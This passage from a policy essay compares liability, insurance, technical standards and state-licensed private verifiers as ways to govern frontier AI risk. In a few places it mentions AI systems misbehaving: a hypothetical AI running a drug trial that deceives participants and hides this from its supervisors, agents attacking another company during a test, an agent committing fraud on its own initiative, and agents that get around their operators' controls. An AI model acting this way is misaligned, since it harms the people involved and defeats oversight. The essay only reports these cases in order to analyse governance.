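| $50 billion | $50 million | Break-even |
| $60 billion | $60 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The saving on the premium alone exceeds the cost of the precaution once the cover passes $50 billion. If the company would also lose $20 billion of its own, it would break even at $30 billion of cover. Either way, the insurer has to lower the premium when the company takes the precaution. Charging every developer the same rate would compensate more victims but give developers no reason to be careful.

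### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, has a different answer to the problem of bankruptcy. Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the courts, so he wants juries to make companies pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it. In his hypothetical example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total.

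The jury also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that sum as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million. A developer that expected such verdicts would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though no one could sue over the catastrophe itself.

Punitive damages equal to the risk a developer created make it expect to pay for the full risk only if a near miss is almost certain to reveal the danger. If a system that posed a $2 billion risk had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that led to a lawsuit, its developer would expect to pay only $200 million. The jury would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil accepts a limit of this kind in *Your AI Breaks It?*. If 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, punitive damages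 can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times larger than the biggest award a company could pay. If only ten happen, the limit falls to ten times that award.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the recklessness requirement, but they have no power to lift the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

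In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds the practical objection that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary so much that a developer might find good lawyers a better investment than safety research. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. Regulators do have to make these estimates, but they can apply one figure to every developer, while two juries may reach very different figures for the same model.

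Another weakness of Weil's scheme is that it works only if a victim sues. The Hugging Face attack was the sort of near miss he has in mind, because the agents took little of value but might have reached much more sensitive systems. The main victim, however, preferred to negotiate.

### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill the gaps that regulation leaves. They agree with Weil that the threat of damages can push companies to do more than the legal minimum, but they doubt it can prevent the largest harms.

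Apart from bankruptcy, the main concern about liability is speed. A lawsuit can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. By the time an appeal court has defined reasonable care for one generation of models, developers may have replaced those models several times. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence a company before any verdict, but only if its lawyers can predict roughly what a court will demand.

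Another concern is that liability may not deter overconfident developers. Suppose five companies estimate the danger of the same kind of model, and the lowest estimate is wrong. The company that made it expects the fewest lawsuits, so it releases the model first. Liability deters companies only from risks they believe in, whereas a rule applies whatever they believe.

Weil accepts much of this criticism of current law and wants legislators to enact strict liability and insurance requirements before cases arise. An insurer would then check the optimist's estimate. His best argument against regulation is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so an agency has no proven method to require. Strict liability rewards a developer for finding one. But a company that could pay for only a fifth of the harm it might cause, as in the example above, will invest too little in looking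 for one. Weil therefore relies heavily on the insurance requirement, because his scheme for near misses faces so many legal obstacles.

Some harms fall outside both kinds of liability. An individual can't sue over AI-written propaganda that affected an election. Weil also concedes that no court would hold a developer liable for a rival's accident, even if the developer had published a model that helped its rivals catch up and the resulting competition made everyone careless. He suggests that open models may need direct regulation for this reason.

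### Ball's objections

Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes during a test and starts defrauding people. He objects to making developers liable when customers misuse their models, and compares developers to telephone and electricity companies. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would blame a power company because a criminal used its electricity. Ball considers AI the same kind of foundational technology, with so many uses that a developer held responsible for all of them would be paying for the misdeeds of society as a whole.

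The comparison between an AI developer and a power company is convincing for ordinary uses. If a burglar asks a chatbot to translate a train timetable, the developer has not meaningfully contributed to the burglary. The comparison is weaker for dangerous uses. A power company cannot tell what customers do with its electricity, whereas a frontier developer trains its model to refuse some requests, can monitor conversations on its own servers and can close suspicious accounts. The developer therefore has a chance to stop a customer who asks for help with a pathogen.

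Phone companies have also acquired duties as they became able to prevent abuse. Since 2021 large American carriers have had to verify caller identification, which makes it harder for fraudsters to fake a number. Ball points out that many industries protected from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in the country. The precedent therefore supports such protection only in exchange for regulation, an arrangement close to the safe harbor he proposes for certified developers.

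The electricity analogy also does not fit AI agents that break the law on their own initiative. In the Rhode Island example, the user asked for a legitimate business and the agent committed the fraud. That resembles a fallen power line more than a customer's misuse of electricity, and Ball agrees that power companies should pay for damage from lines they failed to maintain.

He objects that victims sue whoever has the most money. He cites Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American victim would probably sue Anthropic, even if the start-up had left out the safeguards. This is a real danger, but many states now limit how much a defendant can owe beyond its own share of the fault, and a legislature could apply such a limit to AI.

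Open models create a harder problem because a company that publishes a model for download cannot monitor its users or restore safeguards that they remove. A victim's lawyer could always argue that keeping the model private would have been safer, so Ball expects negligence to become strict liability in practice for open developers. Courts could avoid this by weighing the benefits of open release, but they might not. People who think open release is dangerous may welcome strict liability, since the company that chose to release the model would bear the extra risk.

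Ball's objection to untrained juries is strongest under negligence, where jurors have to decide whether a laboratory tested its model properly. Each side would hire experts to help the jurors, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that many of the best experts have close ties to the companies. Jurors have an easier task under strict liability because they do not have to judge the precautions. Their task would be hardest under Weil's punitive damages, which would require them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened.

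Ball's worry about suing developers has lost political support since the July attack. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a liability shield "good business for them, bad business for the American people", according to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). Stanciuc notes that Altman himself has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

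### How insurers price and police risk

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often a customer will claim and how much each claim will cost, then adding its expenses and a return on the capital it holds in reserve. It can make a customer safer by inspecting before it offers a policy, charging less for good precautions, refusing to cover certain activities, and leaving the customer to pay the first part of any loss. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, combined insurance with regular inspections at a time when boilers often exploded.

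An insurer has a better reason to be strict than an auditor paid by the developer, because the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the danger. But inspection costs money, and an insurer that can protect itself more cheaply by capping its payout or excluding a risk has little reason to learn how a model works. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think people overstate how much insurers do to improve safety.

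In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

Insurers have little claims history from which to estimate AI losses, and they cannot easily see why a model fails. They also fear that many customers will suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will almost never see more than 140. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once,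 the average yearly cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has to pay $10 billion about once a century. It must hold enough capital to survive that year, and it has to charge customers for the cost of holding it.

Some insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and newer firms such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combine insurance with technical assessments. These policies mostly protect businesses that use or sell AI products, with limits in the millions or tens of millions of dollars. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is well under 1% of the cover the hypothetical developer needs.

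### Making cover compulsory

Developers have little reason to insure against losses that would bankrupt them anyway, so supporters of insurance usually want to require it. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under this proposal, a developer that could not find an insurer, or persuade investors to set aside enough capital, could not release the model.

An insurance requirement resembles a licence from a private company, as Weil partly admits when he calls it a hybrid of liability and regulation. Anyone who opposes licensing because officials might be too cautious should worry about insurers too, since they gain nothing from a model's benefits to society. Insurers at least compete for customers, so a developer refused by one can try another. But if every insurer excludes catastrophic AI risk, the requirement becomes a ban on any model whose developer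 cannot cover the risk itself.

Trout therefore proposes that the government sell the insurance. Developers above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts rate it in a regular survey. The survey would be scored with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, each expert earns the most by answering honestly. The government could exclude a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. It would spend the fees on safety research.

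Honest experts can still be wrong. In the extinction tournament described earlier, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's, so the fee for the same training run could differ eightfold depending on whom the government surveyed. A compulsory premium is easier to defend for cyberattacks, where insurers have some data on past losses to estimate risk.

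### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear reactor operators to insure against catastrophe since the industry's early days. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover a large reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without coverage. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the private insurance available, then $60 million, and committed the government to provide another $500 million. The Act capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

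Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. The scheme now has two layers:

- Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the operator of every reactor in the country pays a share, up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this adds roughly $15 billion.

Operators' liability for a nuclear accident is capped at about $16 billion, and Congress has promised to consider further help for victims if damages exceed that. In a serious accident, operators give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. No American accident has come close to the cap, but the Japanese government puts the total cost of Fukushima, including the clean-up, at well over $100 billion.

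The Price-Anderson Act shows that Congress can create a market for a risk that insurers initially refused, but it is less useful for making operators careful. Trout notes that the government's indemnity fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce them. Weil objects to the act's cap on liability because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks this was tolerable for reactors, which regulators knew how to make safe, but not for AI.

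The earlier example supports his objection. If Congress capped the developer's liability at $16 billion, the precaution would save the developer only $16 million a year, compared with $20 million if it had no cap and no insurance.

A shared fund could weaken the incentive further. Suppose five frontier developers agreed to cover any accident up to $50 billion and split the cost equally, with no further liability. Victims would receive far more than one company could pay, but the developer that caused the accident would owe only $10 billion, so the precaution would save it $10 million a year. Nuclear operators also pay equal shares regardless of who caused the accident, though the operator at fault may also lose an expensive reactor. An AI fund would have to charge more dangerous developers more, which would require someone to assess how dangerous each developer is.

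## Technical standards

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, so that manufacturers, buyers and inspectors can work from the same description. An insurer that wants to charge dangerous developers more needs an agreed way to tell how dangerous they are, which a standard can supply. Most standards are voluntary. They appeal to opponents of frontier AI laws because engineers write them and no legislature has to vote.

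### Who writes a standard

Private bodies write most standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, share a committee on AI. Europe has its own bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The experts who draft standards are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, so large companies can afford to send more of them.

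An ISO standard begins as a proposal. If enough members support it, a working group writes a draft, and national bodies comment on it and then vote. ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as general agreement in which no important group still firmly objects on a major point. At the main vote, at least two thirds of the participating countries must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If 30 participating countries vote, with 21 in favor and 9 against, the draft has enough approval at 70% but still fails because 30% oppose it. The drafters then have to win over some of the objectors. The process usually takes about three years.

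NIST, the American standards agency, can publish without anyone's consent, but it consults widely. It released its guide to AI and cybersecurity as a preliminary draft in December 2025, allowed 45 days for comments, and planned to follow it with a fuller public draft, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. These documents are formally guidance, but companies and courts often treat them much like standards.

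### Checking the process or the result

A management standard is used to check whether a company has a sensible process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main one for AI. A company that follows it must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible, assess the risks of its systems, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can omit any of them if it can justify doing so. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

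NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers similar ground under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) but offers no certification. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may apply it "as best suits their needs". They find no clear template for governing frontier development in either the framework or its 2024 supplement on generative AI.

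A performance standard specifies a result. American bicycle helmets, for example, can be made with any foam, but they must keep the acceleration of a test head below 300 g when a laboratory drops the helmeted head onto an anvil.

A company could satisfy a management standard with an unsafe model. For example, it might list help with biological weapons as a risk and require its model to refuse at least 95% of a set of dangerous requests. The model refuses 97%, a committee approves the release, an internal auditor checks the paperwork, and an outside auditor confirms that the company followed its own procedure. But if each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 different wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.97^100). The outside auditor has made no mistake, because the standard lets the company decide how much risk to accept.

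Management standards still have some value, because a company that has to record its decisions will find it harder to ignore a known danger, and the records help investigators afterwards. Kierans and colleagues want NIST to strengthen its framework by asking companies to document why they accepted a risk. They cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima, where officials and operators followed the formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts.

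### How a voluntary standard gains force

A customer can write a standard into a contract, so that a supplier who falls short owes damages or loses the sale. Many businesses already require an information security certificate before they buy software. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted AI contracts to have stronger terms on incident reporting and vendor obligations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Governments have extra influence because they buy so much. NIST has announced that the US centre that evaluates frontier models has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, assess AI during procurement. Contract standards don't affect a developer that can do without the customer's business.

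Insurers can tie premiums or coverage to a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written its own standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for products that pass an audit against it. The policies now on sale are small, which suggests that this approach does little yet to address catastrophic risk.

In court, a standard can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. Kierans and colleagues rely on a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found the owners careless, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues infer that an AI developer could be careless for ignoring NIST's advice even if its competitors ignore it too. They cite NIST's recommendation that developers prepare a plan to halt work on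 a system that poses unacceptable risk. In 2025, they thought many companies were already breaching their duty of care because those companies appeared to have no such plan.

The tugboat case allows a court to demand more than common practice, but it does not turn every suggestion in a voluntary document into a duty. The victim would also have to prove that ignoring the suggestion caused the harm. Companies can use standards in their own defence, by producing an ISO certificate as evidence that they were careful. A court could reject that defence for the same reason the tug owners' defence failed, but a jury may find the certificate persuasive.

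Finally, legislators can adopt a standard into law, either by making it compulsory or by rewarding companies that follow it. Texas, for example, offers a defence under its AI law to companies that substantially comply with NIST's framework. The European Union relies heavily on rewards. *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, an article in the Romanian news outlet Gândul, gives the example of a law that requires toys to be safe but leaves the tests to a standard. A toymaker can show that it complies with the law by following a recognised standard. If it uses another method, it has to prove that the method is good enough. About 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards support EU law or policy in this way.

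### Boiler codes

Steam boilers are the best-known American case of a voluntary standard that became law. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why steamboat boilers exploded. Its members burst boilers on purpose and measured the strength of iron plates. Congress later regulated steamboats, but most boilers on land remained unregulated, and insurers inspected only the boilers they insured.

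In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and Ohio soon followed, so manufacturers faced different rules in different states. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a uniform code, which it finished by early 1915.

The code's main rule for a boiler's shell was a formula:

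P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

In the formula P = StE/(RF), P is the highest pressure allowed, S the tensile strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of solid plate, R the boiler's radius and F a safety factor, which was 5 for new boilers. A boiler with a 30-inch radius might have half-inch plate, made of steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and joints 85% as strong as the plate. It should burst at about 780 pounds per square inch, so the code allowed a fifth of that, or 156. The finished boiler also had to survive a test with water at one and a half times the permitted pressure, or 234 pounds per square inch.

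ASME had no power to enforce its code, but states and cities gradually wrote it into law, and insurers' inspectors checked boilers against it. Explosions became rare even though working pressures rose. Better steel helped too, as did electric motors, which replaced steam engines in many factories.

This history is a weak precedent for using standards in place of law. Massachusetts legislated before ASME appointed its committee, and the code spread because states required companies to follow it. The history supports having legislators impose the duty and engineers supply the details.

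### Whether standards move faster than law

| Document | Who produced it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Practices for AI incidents, 2026 | NIST and two security agencies | About 5 months after a workshop |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | About 9 months |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 18 months |
| Typical ISO standard | National standards bodies | About 3 years |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | 3 years 4 months |
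| First ASME boiler code | Engineering society | Over 3 years |
| Average European standard | European standards bodies | 6 years |

Agency guidance moves faster than law, but standards that need consensus usually don't. SB 53 had a head start because it drew on a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but even with another year added, it would have taken less time than the typical ISO standard. The European Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years and proposed in October 2026 to cut it to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Once adopted, standards tend to be corrected more often than laws. ASME now revises its boiler code every two years, and few legislatures return to a statute that often.

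The EU has already had to postpone legal duties while it waited for standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, and EU legislators agreed. Duties for uses such as hiring moved by sixteen months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by twelve months to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

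Late standards were probably the main cause of the delay to the EU's high-risk AI rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that "standards, specifications and guidelines" had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Commission's original proposal supports this explanation, because the duties would have started soon after the supporting documents were ready, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Legislators later made those dates the fixed start dates.

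The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and national governments struggled to appoint enforcers, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. American and European technology companies had lobbied for weaker rules. In July 2025, when the standards were already late, dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused.

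The law did not force a delay either. A member of the European drafting committee writes in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that companies can comply with the AI Act without certification to a standard. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are late. The missing standards made the original dates hard to defend, especially for small companies that cannot design their own tests. But moving the dates was a political choice, since officials could have kept them and enforced the duties leniently at first.

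The postponement did not affect the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began on time after independent experts drafted a code of practice in under a year.

Setting standards faster also makes the process less open. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let some late AI standards skip the usual final vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, had already found that more than half the members of their AI committee came from companies or consultancies. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

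### What the US centre has produced

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump wants agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Part of its job is to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. None of the center's main public documents sets a result that a frontier model must achieve.

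NIST's most relevant guidance for frontier developers is a list of ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. It was published in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. For example, developers should watch for unexpected activity and confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). These are useful procedures. Broader guidance on AI incidents is still being planned, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

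The centre has also evaluated Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. NIST has published reports on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring AI systems after release. The monitoring report (NIST, 2026) mostly lists gaps and open questions drawn from three workshops and a literature review.

The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments of models, and its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August, the administration finished a framework for testing frontier models before release, but it has kept the document confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what standards it contains (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI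 models remains hidden*). Confidentiality may protect sensitive information, but it prevents customers, insurers and courts from using the framework.

### The missing measurements

The main obstacle is that many frontier AI risks have no agreed measure comparable to a boiler's bursting pressure, and more money would not remove it. The boiler committee could write its formula because engineers already knew how to measure steel and pressure, and agreed on what counted as failure.

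DualChem, a test the company Scale AI developed with the US centre, shows how far measurement has advanced. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. But a committee could not turn these scores into a safety limit, because making a chemical weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and nobody knows whether a model that scores 67% doubles the chance of success or barely changes it.

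Agents are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor has pointed out that earlier methods looked only at the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed errors along the way (Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*). For example, an agent might use a stolen password to book the right flight. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions from a public test, so a high score may be a poor measure of the model's ability. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST programme that tries to prevent this by grading models on data that developers have not seen.

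Supporters of standards reply that nobody will develop good measurements until a drafting committee needs them. Car safety and cryptography provide some evidence for this. In 1972 a US appeals court blocked a federal rule on automatic crash protection, partly because the government had not specified its test dummy well enough for laboratories to get consistent results. The next year the government adopted detailed specifications for a better dummy, based on a General Motors design. In 2016 NIST invited proposals for encryption that could resist future quantum computers, and researchers spent years attacking the candidates. In 2022 two of them took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break a candidate that had survived several rounds.

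These cases show that a demand for a standard can speed up measurement when people already agree on what they are trying to prevent. Crash researchers could compare a dummy's readings with the injuries of real victims, and cryptographers knew what counted as breaking a code. The car example also involved a compulsory rule and a court that insisted on a proper test, so it is weaker evidence of what a voluntary committee would achieve.

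Cyberattacks fit that condition best among frontier risks. A tester can build an isolated network and record whether an agent breaks out of it or attacks a computer it was told to leave alone, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen. A first performance standard could limit how often an agent breaks out or attacks an off-limits computer over thousands of trials.

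## Private verifiers licensed by the state

A standard has little effect unless someone checks whether developers meet it. A government agency could do this, but many opponents of frontier AI laws doubt that agencies have the expertise. *Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes giving the job to private regulators licensed by the government. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies the design of legal systems for AI, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.

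In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants and private regulators work out how to achieve it. Suppose a legislature sets a target that AI agents attack off-limits computers in fewer than one in 10,000 test runs, and licenses four private regulators. One might require developers to install monitoring software, and another might rely on surprise inspections. Each developer must hire one of the four but can choose which and switch later. A regulator that achieves the result more cheaply attracts customers, and one whose customers miss the target can lose its licence.

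This arrangement needs a target that officials can measure, and few exist for frontier AI. Dean Ball's 2025 version, which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, would start without one. Private verifiers would write their own standards, and legislators could set numerical targets, such as a maximum number of incidents, once they had data. Most legislators now call such bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

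### How Ball's scheme works

Ball sets out the scheme in roughly this order:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private verifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can apply to any of these verifiers for a certificate, which shows that it meets the verifier's published standards for safety and security.
3. The verifier audits each developer once a year.
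4. In return, the developer gets a safe harbor. Nobody can sue it in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this shield if the verifier finds that it has stopped complying. The shield also does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The commission audits the verifiers too, and can take away a verifier's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

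Developers in Hadfield and Clark's market must choose a regulator, whereas Ball would let them stay out and remain subject to ordinary tort law. He wants the two systems to compete, so that developers' choices show which they prefer. But those choices would not show which system is safer, because the people a model might injure have no say in them.

A federal commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with members appointed by Congress and the president. Ball would let it license, investigate and shut down verifiers, but would not give it broad power to write rules. This limit is meant to keep politicians from gradually adding unrelated demands, but it also leaves the commission with few options between approving a verifier and shutting it down.

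### What stays outside the shield

If a customer used a certified model to write scam emails, the victims could sue the customer. They could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable for accidents on its own premises and for breaking consumer protection or civil rights statutes. It would also be liable for harm from its own use of a model, including harm from a model that escapes during testing and attacks strangers.

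A certificate would therefore not have protected OpenAI if Hugging Face had sued, because OpenAI's own agents carried out that attack during a test. Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, describes a wider shield that covers all tort claims in the state. Under that version, Hugging Face would have had to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. The narrower version is better because a developer has far more control over its own tests than over its customers.

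Courts would still have to decide what counts as misuse. OpenAI says Adam Raine misused ChatGPT before his suicide, while his parents blame the product. If OpenAI had held a certificate, the two sides would have argued over whether the shield applied before arguing over whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The shield probably would not cover an AI agent that commits fraud when its user asked only for a profitable business, because the user did not misuse the agent.

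The shield matters most when a customer uses a model to cause a catastrophe, the kind of harm frontier laws are meant to prevent. Without a limit on the shield, a certified developer would owe nothing for that harm. Ball suggests that legislators could restrict the shield to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that, the developer might get only a rebuttable presumption that it took reasonable care, or no protection at all. He notes that someone neutral would have to estimate the damage, since the shield is meant to prevent the trial where a court would normally do it.

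### Losing the verifier's licence

If developers can choose their verifier, they may all choose the most lenient. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when a verifier loses its licence, every developer it certified loses the shield. For example, if two developers hire the same lax verifier and one releases a dangerous model, the commission could revoke the verifier's licence. The other developer would then be exposed to lawsuits even if its own models were safe. Careful developers therefore have a reason to avoid verifiers known to be lax.

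The strength of this incentive depends on how long the developer would lose the shield. Suppose a lax verifier saves a developer $20 million a year in testing and delays, and the shield is worth $100 million a year. The commission has a 5% chance each year of revoking the verifier's licence, which would leave the developer without the shield for a year while it got certified elsewhere. The expected loss is 5% × $100 million = $5 million a year, less than the $20 million saved, so the developer should choose the lax verifier. The threat of revocation would deter it only if the annual chance of revocation were above 20%.

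The threat is stronger if revocation also removes protection against claims about earlier years. If those claims would cost another $500 million, the expected cost rises to 5% × $600 million = $30 million, and the developer should choose a stricter verifier. Ball's outline leaves open whether revocation would apply retroactively.

Harsher penalties are also harder to impose. If four of the five largest developers used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Those companies would all lobby against revocation, and officials might reasonably worry about the economic damage. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. A verifier that is only slightly too lenient might therefore never lose its licence.

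Financial auditing had a similar problem. A criminal conviction in 2002 destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, and its clients had to find new auditors. When prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters three years later, they settled for $456 million and a promise of reform. Many observers thought prosecutors were afraid to reduce the four remaining firms to three. The market for frontier AI verifiers would probably be even smaller.

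A grace period would make revocation easier to use. Companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms, must retain an approved adviser that vouches for them. If a company loses its adviser, the exchange suspends its shares and gives it a month to find another. A legislature could also let the commission fine verifiers, stop them from taking new clients, or make them post a bond that they forfeit for negligence. Officials would be more willing to use these penalties because they don't hurt innocent developers, but sparing developers also gives them less reason to avoid lax verifiers.

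### Developers who stay out

A developer can leave Ball's scheme at any time and lose only the liability shield. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht worries that a company would leave when it believed it was about to release something that would transform the world. Such a company might care little about lawsuits that would take years to reach court, and it could release its product without any verifier having checked it. Leicht concedes that such cases are unusual, but thinks much of the danger lies in them.

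Leicht concludes that governments must keep enough expertise to intervene before a dangerous release. But if private verifiers handle the routine work, legislators may see little reason to pay for public experts as well. The scheme could then weaken government further, which is a serious problem for anyone who supports private verification because government is already weak. The federal FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so they could not leave the scheme, but government would still need officials who can act on a bad report.

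National security concerns could also narrow the market. A developer that works closely with the military might argue that its models are too secret for a private verifier to examine. The government could instead require verifiers to have strong security, but Leicht points out that few new verifiers could then afford to enter.

Ball's scheme also depends on developers fearing tort law. If legislators fixed the faults Ball sees in tort law, fewer developers would want a shield from liability. Leicht objects that the scheme therefore gives legislators a reason to keep a bad liability system, which would also burden the next new technology. A legislature could avoid this by making verification compulsory, or by offering a smaller reward, as California has tried, and accepting that fewer developers will join.

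### California's version

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation and backed a California bill, SB 813. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes a version that would have shielded developers from tort claims if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, although Weil had written in July that it had failed.

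The shield had been removed by then. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq considers the phrase unclear but expects that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. A company could probably have used an audit as evidence of care anyway, so the law may add little. An audit might also help the victim if it listed a fault that the company never fixed.

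The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must show that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. Each IVO will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding that could affect its independence.

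The agency must also let companies reuse earlier audits that satisfy similar requirements, including audits against ISO 42001. Reuse saves money, but ISO 42001 audits mostly check whether a company has a sensible process. If the agency interprets "similar" loosely, a developer could complete much of an IVO audit without anyone testing its model again.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that companies will volunteer for verification to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. California's law offers very little legal clarity, so the signal has to be the main incentive. It may be enough for a company selling to hospitals or banks, which ask for proof of safety. It is less likely to persuade a developer that already has all the customers it can serve.

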